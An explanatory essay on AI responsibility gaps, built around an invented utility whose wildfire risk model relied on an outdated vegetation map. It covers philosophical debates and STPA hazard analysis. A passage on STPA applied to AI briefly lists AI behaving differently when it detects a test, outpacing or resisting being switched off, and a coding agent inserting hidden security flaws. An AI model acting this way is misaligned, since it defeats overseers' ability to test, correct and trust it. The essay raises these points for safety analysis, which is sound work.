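Moral accountability is the ordinary expectation that people can explain their actions to one another. Suppose a man who lost his house meets the duty manager in a shop and asks why she left the power on. She can tell him that the score was low, but not why. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a software diagnosis to a patient. A popular remedy is explainable AI, a set of techniques for showing how a model's inputs led to its output. Here it might have shown the duty manager that the score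 was low mainly because the trees near the line were recorded as short. That would have explained the score correctly, even though the trees were no longer short. Printing the survey date beside the score would have helped her more, because she could have seen that the data was old.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps. A manager who knows a system is unpredictable, has been properly trained, and chooses to use it anyway can answer for that choice without understanding the system's inner workings.

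Public accountability is more formal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use a definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which the person answers to a forum that can also impose consequences. They have government agencies in mind, but a private utility that can black out a town has similar power, and its regulator is a public body. Suppose the invented regulator requires a report after every shutoff but none after an evening when the power stayed on. The 40 households then have no document to read. If they ask for one, the utility may reply that its contract with the map supplier is confidential, and the developer has no duty to attend a public hearing.

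This pattern has a history in public administration. Officials who met citizens face to face once had much of the discretion in individual cases. As agencies adopted software, that discretion moved to engineers and data analysts, often at outside companies, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of welfare systems they ran for American states. When organisations also share data, people harmed by a wrong entry may not know whom to ask.

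Active responsibility, the forward-looking kind, can be missing long before a fire starts. Sometimes people do not realise that they have a duty, and sometimes they know but lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. These cases need different remedies. If nobody at the utility thinks the age of the map is their responsibility, management should assign it to someone. But if an analyst on the mapping team knows the map is old and has asked twice for money to replace it, telling her again that she is responsible will achieve very little. She needs a budget, or a manager who is obliged to answer her.

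A utility can find this gap in advance more easily than the other three, and closing it narrows them. Once a named person has the duty and the means to keep the maps current, the regulator and the man in the shop have someone to ask, and an outdated map is evidence that she, or whoever took away the means, has failed to do something.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own remedy is "meaningful human control", an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. They require a system, including the people in it, to meet two conditions:

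- Tracking means that the whole system responds to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the relevant people.
- Tracing means that for each relevant action at least one person in the chain understands what the system can and cannot do, and is aware of her own moral role and able to fulfil it.

The utility fails on tracking because its score did not respond to two years of growth. The failure on tracing is more instructive. The analyst knew the date of the map, the developer knew how heavily the model relied on tree height, and neither knew what the other did. The executive could have stopped the use of the model on that circuit, but she knew neither fact. Together they had the knowledge and authority to prevent the fire, but none of them had both. The proposal is, by its own account, still only an outline, but a utility can already put the tracing question to every link in its chain.

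### Doubts about the gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies to Matthias by whether people think the gaps exist and, if so, whether they think the gaps matter. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gaps exist. Danaher summarises Tigard's case as a dilemma. If the harm can be traced to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If it cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, nobody is responsible and it was a mistake to look for a culprit. On this view, either the executive should have asked about the map or nobody is to blame for the fire.

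The dilemma is a good reply to anyone who thinks every harm must have a culprit. It does less for the utility, whose own choices affect which half applies. By never giving anyone the duty to check the map, the utility made it more likely that a fire would count as a misfortune. An employer that can make accidents blameless by leaving duties unassigned has a bad incentive, whether or not anyone calls the result a gap. The dilemma is also only about blame, so it doesn't help the duty manager decide what to say in the shop.

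Peter Königs takes a more moderate view, accepting that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but thinking that they need not be a problem. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that this position is incoherent, because a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection seems too quick, since Königs could describe the same situation in neutral words and ask again what is bad about it. For the fire, the answer depends on what else happens. If the 40 households soon receive full compensation and the utility replaces its maps, the lack of a culprit may do them little harm. If neither happens, blaming the company may be their only way to put pressure on it.

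Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a related argument, discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, that compares AI with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if the technology reduces the total risk and minimises the risk to each person involved. They hold that the tolerance for failure should be as low as is technologically feasible. The old map clearly fails this test, since the utility could have bought a new one. The second condition also protects the 120 customers who depend on medical equipment, because a low total risk could otherwise hide a high risk to them.

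Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this proposal assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what reasonable care means for AI. Engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, but nobody has yet settled them for AI. They also fear that a standard based on technical feasibility leaves the decision to experts, who may honestly believe they did enough. Courts in English-speaking countries have had a similar problem with medical negligence, and have moved away from relying only on what doctors say is acceptable practice.

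Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that there are responsibility gaps, because they think a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They argue that there can instead be a control gap, where people lack enough control to keep the risk at a morally acceptable level. Of all the replies, theirs best fits the case of the old map. The utility lacked adequate control on every evening after the map went out of date, including the many when nothing burned, and it could have discovered this without waiting for a fire. But their account needs a standard of acceptable risk. At the utility that standard is the threshold, so the executive who set it has to be able to defend it as well as meet it.

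Danaher, a legal scholar, goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He starts from tragic choices, where moral obligations conflict so badly that any decision leaves something wrong behind it, as when a doctor has one ventilator for two patients. People may persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the psychological burden. Each response does some harm, and Danaher thinks that passing the choice to a machine can sometimes do less harm than passing it to another person, who would have to bear the burden instead. People who do this have to accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result. He limits the claim, saying that some machines make tragic choices worse.

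A shutoff can be a tragic choice in Danaher's sense, because leaving the power on puts a town at risk and cutting it puts the medical customers at risk. A duty manager might understandably be glad to let a model decide. But the model only compares its estimate with a threshold, and the executive decided months earlier how to weigh the town against those customers. Delegating to the model mostly moves the tragic choice from the duty manager to the executive, who has more time and better advice. That may well be an improvement, but it does not create a responsibility gap. Danaher's argument would not excuse the utility's failure to update the old map, because no moral obligation conflicted with updating it.

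### Holding a network or a company responsible

Matthias looked for one person with enough control. Luciano Floridi and Christian List have each suggested looking for something larger.

Floridi starts from the premise that many small actions, none good or bad in itself, can add up to a harmful result. He proposes holding every agent in the network that helped cause the result fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Agents can then try to show that the default should not apply to them. He calls this faultless responsibility and models it partly on strict liability, which makes someone legally answerable for a harm without proof of fault. If everyone in the network knows the rule in advance, each has a reason to check what the others are doing. For example, the map supplier might telephone the utility instead of printing a date in a file.

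Under Floridi's rule, the supplier who printed the date and the executive who never asked for it would be held equally responsible for the fire by default. The list of people held responsible could be long, because a broad causal test such as NESS counts so many contributors. People could then argue that they should be excused, and their success would depend on who had which duty. Formal measures of how widely responsibility is spread can help at this stage once the utility has assigned those duties.

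List's approach depends on group agency, the idea that a well-organised group can form judgements and act on them as an agent in its own right. His work with Philip Pettit shows why a group's judgement may differ from its members' judgements. Suppose three managers at the utility must decide whether staff may use the model on this circuit. Company policy allows it only if the map is recent enough and the developer has tested the model on similar terrain. The votes in the table are invented.

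| Manager | Is the map recent enough? | Has the model been tested on similar terrain? | Should staff use the model here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each condition, both pass and it must approve the model. If it votes directly on approval, it rejects the model by two to one. Suppose the company uses the first method because it wants its decisions to have stated reasons. It then approves a model that most of the committee would have rejected. After the fire, B can say that she was against it, C can say that he was right about the map, and A made an honest mistake, so none of them deserves much blame. The company, however, faced a choice with lives at stake, had the survey date in its own files and had the power to refuse, so it meets the usual conditions for blame.

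Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less hopeful about companies, which they list with bureaucracies among the sources of culpability gaps. They quote a description of such entities as having "no soul to blame and no body to kick". A regulator can still put real pressure on a company through its money, licence and reputation. Thompson's worry remains, since blaming only the company treats everyone inside it alike. List's approach also applies only within a single organisation. The supplier, the developer, the utility and the regulator do not make joint decisions, so they do not form one agent. Floridi's default would cover all four, which is an advantage when a failure involves several contracts.

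### Could the model bear a share?

List has also suggested that some AI systems are enough like group agents to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility, and Tigard accepts that some kinds of responsibility might apply to some machines. If they are right, the utility could perhaps partly blame the model for the fire.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, claims to prove that it is impossible for a large class of systems. Sarma begins from a distinction between an agent, which norms can govern, and an instrument, which people can only check for accuracy. A witness and a courtroom recording may both establish that the defendant was at the scene, but only the witness has a duty to be truthful. On Sarma's account, an agent needs two capacities:

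- It must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no amount of benefit can outweigh them.
- It must be able to stop when it is about to cross such a boundary, even if carrying on has the highest expected value.

The paper criticises language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that would rank highly. This training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one number. Sarma argues that a system built to maximise one number can only trade values against each other, so it can never treat any of them as absolute.

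The weakest step in this argument is from how developers train a system to how it works afterwards. Optimising a single number during training might still produce a system that behaves as though some things are forbidden. Natural selection is arguably comparable, since it favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced humans who keep promises. Sarma's example of an autopilot with contradictory instruments is also doubtful. There, the autopilot keeps optimising smoothly, while a human pilot realises that continuing is impermissible. But real autopilots can be designed to disconnect when their readings disagree, as the one on Air France Flight 447 did in 2009. Sarma could reply that disconnecting only follows a rule written by engineers and is not a response to a norm.

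Even if we accept that reply, the practical point still holds for the utility. A fixed rule that stopped the model from scoring any circuit with a map more than a year old would have prevented this error, without the model needing to understand duty. The utility's models estimate probabilities and are not language models, so Sarma's proof doesn't strictly cover them, but there is even less reason to consider them agents.

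*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns because doing so is useful. Leibo and colleagues think that the bundle can be divided and that asking what an AI really is leads nowhere. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, in a law that recognises it as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people. Leibo and colleagues see this as a practical way to improve how the river is governed where two legal traditions meet. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage it caused, although nobody believes the ship is conscious. This helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, because the ship is in the harbour.

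Leibo and colleagues consider an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, nobody is left to sue. They suggest that the law could treat such an agent as a person for the limited purpose of letting a court seize its funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable identity, perhaps through official registration, so that courts and victims could find it.

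The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because Sarma asks whether an AI can be responsible for what it does, while Leibo and colleagues ask whether being able to sanction one would be useful. A court can sell a ship even though the ship does not understand norms, so the case for arresting ownerless software would hold even if Sarma's proof were sound, though that case would not show that the software deserved blame.

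Neither paper gives the utility a reason to assign a share of responsibility to its model. The model has an owner who can be found, and it has no money of its own. Arresting it would mean switching it off, which the utility can do itself. Making it a legal person could also leave the 40 households worse off if the company then argued that they should sue the software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly fear that proposals for "electronic personhood", which the European Parliament discussed in 2017, could distract people from asking who should have prevented the harm. They have the same concern about schemes that pay victims without finding fault.

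### Questions to ask before a fire

A utility can look for gaps in responsibility without settling these debates. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility people have on paper and the control they have in practice. In its method for software built on generative AI, analysts describe how the system behaves and what role each person plays, look for mismatches, and write a requirement for human oversight to remove each one. They record every step in a table so that others can check the reasoning. In a small trial, experts gave the resulting requirements higher average scores than those from a standard method on six of seven measures of quality. Most of the participants were students, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real industrial project.

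The same comparison between what is on paper and what happens in practice works for the shutoff. The questions in the table below are meant to be asked before anything has gone wrong, and the answers are what the fictional utility would have said the day before its fire. Active responsibility comes first because its question can be answered without an accident and its remedy makes the others easier. The table includes compensation only where control was impossible, because paying the 40 households would not have updated the map.

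| Gap | Question to ask | Answer at the invented utility | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active responsibility | Whose job is it to prevent this failure, and do they have the time, money and authority to do it? | Nobody's, or an analyst's who has no budget | Duty: give the task to a named position, with the means to carry it out |
| Culpability | If this score is wrong, who could know it and also act on it? | Three people hold the necessary knowledge and power, and none has all of it | Control: bring the knowledge and the authority together. Compensation: pay victims of errors that nobody could have foreseen |
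| Moral accountability | Can the person who gives the order explain it to someone it harms, without just quoting the score? | No, because her screen shows neither the reasons nor the age of the data | Explanation: show the main inputs, their dates and their known weaknesses |
| Public accountability | Which outside body can demand answers from every organisation in the chain, and from what records? | The regulator, but only after a shutoff and only from the utility | Explanation: report decisions to leave the power on, and secure access to suppliers' records |

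## Deriving duties from the hazards

Before a utility can assign every duty to a named position, it needs a list of the duties. Listing what the person in each job already does would leave out any duty that nobody has. At the invented utility, this method would have missed the duty to check the age of the vegetation map. Safety engineers therefore start with the harm they want to prevent, work back to what people must do to prevent it, and only then decide who will do it.

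One way to derive duties from hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for inadequate control throughout a system, including its organisations.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident theory by MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, such as a tank corroding, weakening and bursting, and engineers prevent it by breaking a link. Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that this model leaves out a growing share of accidents, in which every part does what its designers intended but the parts together cause harm.

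She treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, gives commands to keep a process within limits. It uses feedback to update its process model, which is its representation of the process. Accidents can happen when the limits are wrong, feedback is late or missing, or the process model no longer matches the facts.

Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance by warming it with a liquid, ethylbenzene. The liquid reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the route to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. The system worked as designed, but it trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. Everyone involved had believed that the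 catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, because tests had once shown this. The catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests.

The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms, so an inquiry into them alone would have found plenty to criticise. But they had no training in starting the plant, they expected alarms during a restart, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Managers had let them write their own instructions, which no safety engineer reviewed. Government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper. Leveson counts the managers and inspectors as controllers too, and argues that every controller needs responsibility, the authority to give commands, and accountability, which depends partly on feedback. The analyst at the invented utility who knew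 the map was old, but had no budget to replace it, had some responsibility but no authority.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to the ranking measure that PG&E reports for its outage model. They reviewed research on disasters including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and drew six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, work in a permanent rush and suppress bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and they leave hard decisions to operators, who then take the blame. Because the review covers cases that ended badly, it cannot show how many organisations with the same habits avoided disaster, but it does show that the liability sink is much older than AI.

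### Losses and hazards

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify commands that could cause a hazard, and work out what could lead to those commands. The shutoff example here is illustrative.

A loss is anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The invented utility lists two:

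- **L-1:** A fire started by a power line kills or injures people or destroys homes.
- **L-2:** An outage kills or injures people.

If the utility listed only the fire, the analysis would imply that cutting the power is always safe.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. It must be something the utility can control, so a high wind is not a hazard in this sense. The utility again lists two:

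- **H-1:** A line carries current while a spark from it could start a fire that crews cannot contain (leads to L-1).
- **H-2:** People who depend on electricity are without it and have had no warning or support (leads to L-2).

Leveson and Thomas advise against describing hazards with words like "unsafe", because they don't specify the danger. The same objection applies to "a live line in dangerous conditions", which would be a more natural description of H-1. The definition also has to hold whether the utility's risk score is right or wrong, because a wrong score is one possible cause of the hazard. Defining H-1 as "a live line with an estimated risk above 0.2 percent" would therefore be a serious mistake. On the evening of the fire the estimate was 0.09 percent, so by that definition there was no hazard.

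The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint meant to prevent it. A line must not carry current while a spark could start an uncontainable fire, and people who depend on electricity must have warning and support before they lose it. Further constraints cover what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. For example, if a line stays live in such conditions, the utility must detect faults quickly and keep any fire small. The constraint on outages requires support, so it also gives the analysts a reason to consider lending batteries, which the break-even formula did not give them.

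### Commands and feedback

The control structure shows who gives commands to whom, and what each controller finds out afterwards. This is a simplified version for the invented utility.

| Controller | Commands | Who or what receives them | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Limits on shutoffs; method for weighing risk | Utility's management | A report after each shutoff |
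| Executive | Threshold; procedure; budgets | Duty manager, developers, mapping and records teams | Costs, complaints and shift reports |
| Developers | Model updates; limits on the model's use | Risk model and its users | Test results and past outages |
| Duty manager | Cut the power; restore it | Control-room staff | Risk score, meteorologist's advice and field reports |
| Control-room staff | Open the breaker; close it | Circuit breaker, the switch that isolates the circuit | Breaker position and current in the line |

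The risk model's score is part of the duty manager's feedback. The model is not listed as a controller because it cannot command anything. If the utility let it open the breaker, the analysts would have to give it its own row and examine its commands as they examine the duty manager's.

The last column shows that the regulator has no report on evenings when the power stays on, and that the developers see past outages but have no regular report of how old the maps are.

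### Four ways a command can cause harm

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because a controller gives it, withholds it, gives it at the wrong time or holds it for the wrong length of time. The next table applies these four cases to the duty manager's order to cut the power.

| Kind | Example | Hazard | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld when needed | She leaves the power on while tall eucalyptus trees stand within reach of the line | H-1 | The score is low because the tree map is two years old |
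| Given when harmful | She cuts the power on an evening of low fire danger, and medical customers have no batteries | H-2 | The model doubles the true risk because its developers fitted it to another region |
| Given at the wrong time | She cuts the power two hours after the wind has risen | H-1 | She waited for battery deliveries, and nobody had worked out how long they take |
| Held for the wrong duration | She restores power in a lull, before crews have checked the line | H-1 | Her screen shows the wind speed but not the progress of the patrol |

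The order can also be held too long, for example if the power stays off after the line is clear and the batteries run out. Even a correct order can go wrong on its way to the breaker, for example because of an error in the grid map.

The low score is the hardest of these causes to deal with, because the model is wrong with high confidence. The duty manager's belief is reasonable but false, and the meteorologist does not correct her because he is checking the wind, while the error concerns the trees. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of this problem, in which the person in charge assumes that an AI system is still operating in the conditions its developers trained it for, but those conditions have changed and nobody monitoring the system has noticed.

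Telling the duty manager to be more sceptical would not help much. The false score looks just like the sound ones, so she would have to distrust all of them equally. Somebody else has to prevent the error or make it visible to her.

### From constraints to duties

Each cause leads to a more specific constraint, and each constraint to a duty. Each duty also needs its own feedback, because nobody can keep something within limits without knowing its current state. The table does not name who holds each duty, because the utility must identify the duties before it can assign them. The one-year time limit is illustrative.

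| Duty | Constraint it enforces | What the holder must do | Feedback the holder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map age | Nobody relies on a score that uses outdated tree data | Replace old maps, and withhold the score for any circuit whose tree data are over a year old | Survey dates for each circuit and inspectors' reports of new growth |
| Calibration | The model's probabilities match what happens on the utility's own lines | Compare predictions with outcomes every season, and correct or withdraw the model where they differ | Outage and ignition records for each circuit, with causes |
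| Disagreement | The duty manager knows before she decides if the forecast and the score conflict | Compare the two and explain any difference to her | The model's main inputs and live wind readings |
| Support | People who depend on electricity have warning and backup power before a shutoff | Keep the customer list current, warn each household and deliver batteries | A reply from each household, since a sent message may go unread |
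| Timing | The shutoff takes effect before the wind rises | Set a latest decision time for each circuit, allowing for deliveries and switching | New forecasts as they arrive and delivery times from past events |
| Restoration | Power stays off until the line is clear, and no longer | Patrol the whole line, then restore supply | Crew reports for each section, wind at the line and remaining battery life |
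| Switching | The order isolates the intended line | Check the grid map against the equipment, and confirm each operation | Breaker positions and current readings |
| Standby | A fault on a line that stays live does not become a large fire | Place observers and crews near circuits just below the threshold | Scores close to the threshold, live wind readings and crew locations |
| Review | The threshold reflects the risk of leaving power on as well as the cost of cutting it | Re-examine evenings when the power stayed on, and report the results | Scores recalculated with corrected data, and patrols of a sample of live lines |

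A new duty can create a new problem, so analysts repeat the steps. Withholding a score because the map is old keeps the duty manager from trusting a bad score, but it leaves her with none. The utility then needs a fallback, such as sending a crew to check the trees, or assuming they have grown and using the higher chance of failure. Under that assumption, the procedure would have recommended a shutoff on the evening of the fire.

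### The evenings when nothing happened

A narrower analysis would miss the review duty. It would examine either the model's accuracy and data or the duty manager's training, screen and workload, but not the executive, who sets the threshold and receives badly lopsided feedback.

The executive hears from angry customers and the accounts department after every shutoff, and the regulator gets a report. When the power stays on and nothing burns, she hears nothing, even if a branch missed the line by luck, so almost everything she learns is a reason to raise the threshold for shutting off power.

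Suppose she does raise the threshold, from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, and the invented circuit then has 20 evenings with a true risk of 0.3 percent each. All 20 would have triggered a shutoff recommendation under the old threshold, and none do under the new one. She avoids $80 million in shutoff costs and takes on an expected fire loss of $120 million. Yet if the evenings are independent, the chance of no catastrophic fire on any of them is 0.997²⁰, or about 94 percent, so the worse policy will almost certainly look like a success. Barrett and colleagues describe the same mistake in AI safety, where organisations relax their safeguards after an accident-free period that may have been luck.

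To correct this, the utility would recalculate the scores for windy evenings with better data and send crews to inspect some of the lines that stayed live. If it had done this on an earlier windy evening, crews could have found the eucalyptus before the fire. Barrett and colleagues include a similar check in an invented example, in which an AI system scans chat messages for bomb threats and staff sample both flagged and unflagged conversations.

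The results should also go to someone who did not set the threshold. Kroll and colleagues describe how an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt it. The bank's risk department responded by changing assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. An executive under pressure could do much the same by lowering the assumed cost of a fire. If the regulator also saw the results, the change would be harder to hide.

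### What other methods reveal

In failure modes and effects analysis, a common older method, engineers list the components, consider how each could fail, and estimate how likely and serious each failure would be. For the shutoff, they might list a dead weather station, a crashed server and a jammed breaker. This produces useful maintenance duties for whoever looks after each part. The engineers would probably not list the old map, because it had not failed.

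Leveson and Thomas explain that this approach works when components behave independently and do not affect one another through feedback. Their example comes from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, and the cars could not leave until tow trucks arrived. The ferries and the devices had worked as designed, so a list of failures would not have included the problem.

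In HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), an older method common in the chemical industry, teams look for deviations from the intended operation, such as a pipe with no flow. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison of HAZOP with her own method, STPA, at a fertiliser plant as the most scientific so far. Experienced teams applied the two methods separately, without knowing that the plant had had a hydrogen fire. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas supply valve that contributed to the fire. The comparison covered only one plant, and Leveson is not a neutral judge of STPA.

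Unlike STPA, the older methods can produce probabilities, which the utility needs to set its threshold. STPA can show that someone must review the threshold, but not that it should be 0.2 percent. A utility would sensibly use failure analysis for its equipment and STPA for the whole decision.

A safety case does a different job. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The utility would begin with a limited claim, break it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each:

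- **Main claim:** Duty managers may use the model's score for this circuit when the tree data are less than a year old and the wind is within the range tested.
- **Accuracy:** Under those conditions, the model's probabilities match the outcomes. The evidence is a season of predictions compared with outages.
- **Oversight:** The duty manager can recognise and overrule a bad score in time. The evidence is a series of realistic drills.
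- **Maintenance:** Staff replace the maps before they expire. The evidence is the survey dates and a funded contract.

The conditions in the main claim describe the model's operational design domain, the documented conditions for which somebody has validated it. Outside those conditions, the utility has no argument for using the score.

Kroll and colleagues point out that an organisation can name who makes, challenges and later revises each claim, and who settles disputes. A safety case can therefore show who vouches for the model, while STPA shows what people must do for the claims to be true. The two fit together well because the constraints from STPA can become claims in the safety case. The three smaller claims above correspond to the duties on calibration, disagreement and map age.

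The main danger of a safety case is that its writers set out to prove what they already want to believe. Leveson cites the official report on the 2006 crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which concluded that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for unsafe features. Appointing a critic may not solve this. Kroll and colleagues note that experiments have found that an official devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues see the role as a formality. Before the Challenger disaster, several engineers warned about launching in the cold, but they could not stop the launch. A critic at the utility would need access to the data and some power to delay the model's use.

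### STPA applied to AI

Few researchers have tried STPA on AI systems, and the published studies mostly show that the method can be used. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, came closest to a real public decision. They studied software that caseworkers in a Dutch city use when deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits. The researchers asked how much of the surrounding system an outsider could understand from the city's public register of algorithms, which lists the software.

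The researchers interviewed city staff, drafted a map from public information, and asked people from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to correct it. Six of the study's eight participants annotated the map. The researchers combined the results and carried out the rest of the STPA themselves. The register emphasised that caseworkers make the final decision, but a participant from a civil society group objected that it did not show the conditions in which caseworkers would have to disagree with the software. The researchers used this objection to construct a scenario in which personal data are out of date, a caseworker trusts the software's recommendation, and a citizen wrongly loses benefits.

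They also found a missing feedback loop much like the invented utility's. In its own assessment of the software, the city described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If staff handle complaints one at a time and nobody counts the errors, nobody may notice that the software keeps making the same mistake. The scenarios are hypothetical and the study found no evidence of rights violations, but it suggests that outsiders can find gaps that don't show up in documents. A utility might therefore invite a fire chief and some medical customers to correct its map of the decision.

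Barrett and colleagues worked more abstractly. They examined each part of a single control loop, in which people supervise a system containing AI, to see how features of AI could undermine control. For example, an AI may act faster than its supervisors can respond, behave differently when it detects a test, or become so useful that nobody is willing to switch it off. They collected these possibilities in a table of prompts for safety analysts and tried it on their hypothetical chat-monitoring system. They found the table easy to apply and many of the prompts relevant.

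This is a weak test, because the researchers wrote the prompts, invented the system and judged the fit, and they did not compare STPA with any other method. They also left out management, regulators and AI that advises a human controller, and the shutoff decision depends on all three. Barrett and colleagues do cite earlier work by Simon Mylius on an AI coding agent that might insert hidden security flaws. He found that STPA could identify causes that less structured analysis might miss.

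### Limits of the method

There is little evidence that STPA works for learned systems. The Dutch software applies written legal rules, not learned ones, and the loss-of-control study used an invented system. STPA may well work for them too, since an analyst can ask how old a map is without understanding a neural network. It helps less when a model is wrong for reasons nobody can identify. Analysts can then require monitoring and a fallback, but they cannot say in advance which scores to distrust.

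The method's cost is also uncertain. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison STPA had found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. They referred readers to workshop presentations and gave no figures. In 2026 Leveson wrote that very few scientific comparisons exist and that many published ones have weaknesses, including inexperienced STPA teams. The work also grows quickly with the number of commands. The five controllers in the invented utility's table give 11 kinds of command. Checking each for the four kinds of error makes 44 questions, and three possible causes for each would make 132 scenarios. A second circuit or a supplier would add more. A small utility would have to concentrate on the commands most directly connected to its two losses.

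The results depend heavily on the analysts' choices. If they leave out harm from the outage, nobody gets a duty to deliver batteries. De Troya and colleagues argue that such choices are political, because someone decides what appears on the map. The ombudsmen's staff in their study complained that the map lacked the human side of the decision. An executive who sees a box marked "medical customers" gets little idea of what a night without power means to somebody who relies on a breathing machine.

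STPA also cannot settle who deserves blame, partly by design. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson wrote that the most effective accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn. Investigators use a related method, CAST, after accidents with the same aim. This approach makes it easier for people to admit mistakes, but explaining a decision does not excuse it. Kroll and colleagues go further, writing that responsibility for accidents lies with the system as a whole. Taken literally, that would bring back the problem of many hands, because no particular person would have to answer for an accident. The list of duties can establish that somebody should have replaced the old map, but whether the executive who refused the money deserves blame depends on what she knew about the trees and what else she had to pay for.

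## Assigning the duties and checking for gaps and overlaps

The nine duties that came out of the hazard analysis still have no holders. The quickest way to fill the list would be to give most of them to the duty manager, since she is on shift and already watches the risk screen. She would fail at several of them however hard she tried, though, and it would be unfair to blame her for that. To hold a duty fairly, a person needs:

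- **Authority** to give the command, or spend the money, that the duty calls for.
- **Information** that shows when to act and what to do.
- **Time** to act before the harm occurs, alongside other work.
- **Competence** to judge the information and carry out the task.

Organisations often give an advisory group a duty without the authority to carry it out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that a governance council which can recommend but not decide is only a committee. A lack of information is easier to overlook than a lack of authority, because a person with the power to prevent harm looks responsible for it. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use the example of drawing straws. Alice holds out two straws, and Bob has the power to pick the long one. Nobody would blame him for picking the short one, because he can't tell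 which is which. On the evening of the invented fire, the duty manager could have cut the power, but she could not tell from a score of 0.09 percent that she should.

The next table applies the conditions to three of the duties and names the person who would seem the natural choice for each. The details are illustrative.

| Duty | Natural choice | Authority | Information | Time | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
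| Map age | Mapping analyst | No: she has no budget and cannot withhold a score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreement | Meteorologist | Yes: he can tell the duty manager | Partly: he sees the wind but not the tree heights | No: 12 circuits at 15 minutes each take three hours, and he has two | Partly: he knows weather, not trees |
| Timing | Duty manager | Yes | Partly: the customer team knows how long battery deliveries take | No: the work falls on her busiest evening | Yes |

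Each "no" is a reason to supply what is missing or to move the duty. The head of mapping should hold the duty on map age, with a budget and the power to withhold a score, while the analyst does the daily work. For the duty on disagreement, software could show the inputs that most affect each score and flag the circuits where a live reading or a crew's report contradicts them. If it flags four of the 12 circuits, the meteorologist needs one hour to check them. He also needs someone he can call about trees. The customer team could solve the timing problem by working out delivery times before the fire season, so that the duty manager only has to meet a deadline shown on her screen.

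### Modelling who is responsible for what

Checking duty holders one at a time cannot reveal a duty that nobody wrote down, or two people undoing each other's work. Ryan and colleagues designed diagrams to find such problems. The basic unit is a statement of the form "actor is responsible for occurrence". An actor is a person, an institution or an AI-based system. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, marked with an asterisk if an AI system produces it. The analyst also states the type of responsibility. For example, the mapping team is *role*-responsible for replacing old maps, and after the fire the model is *causally* responsible for the low score*.

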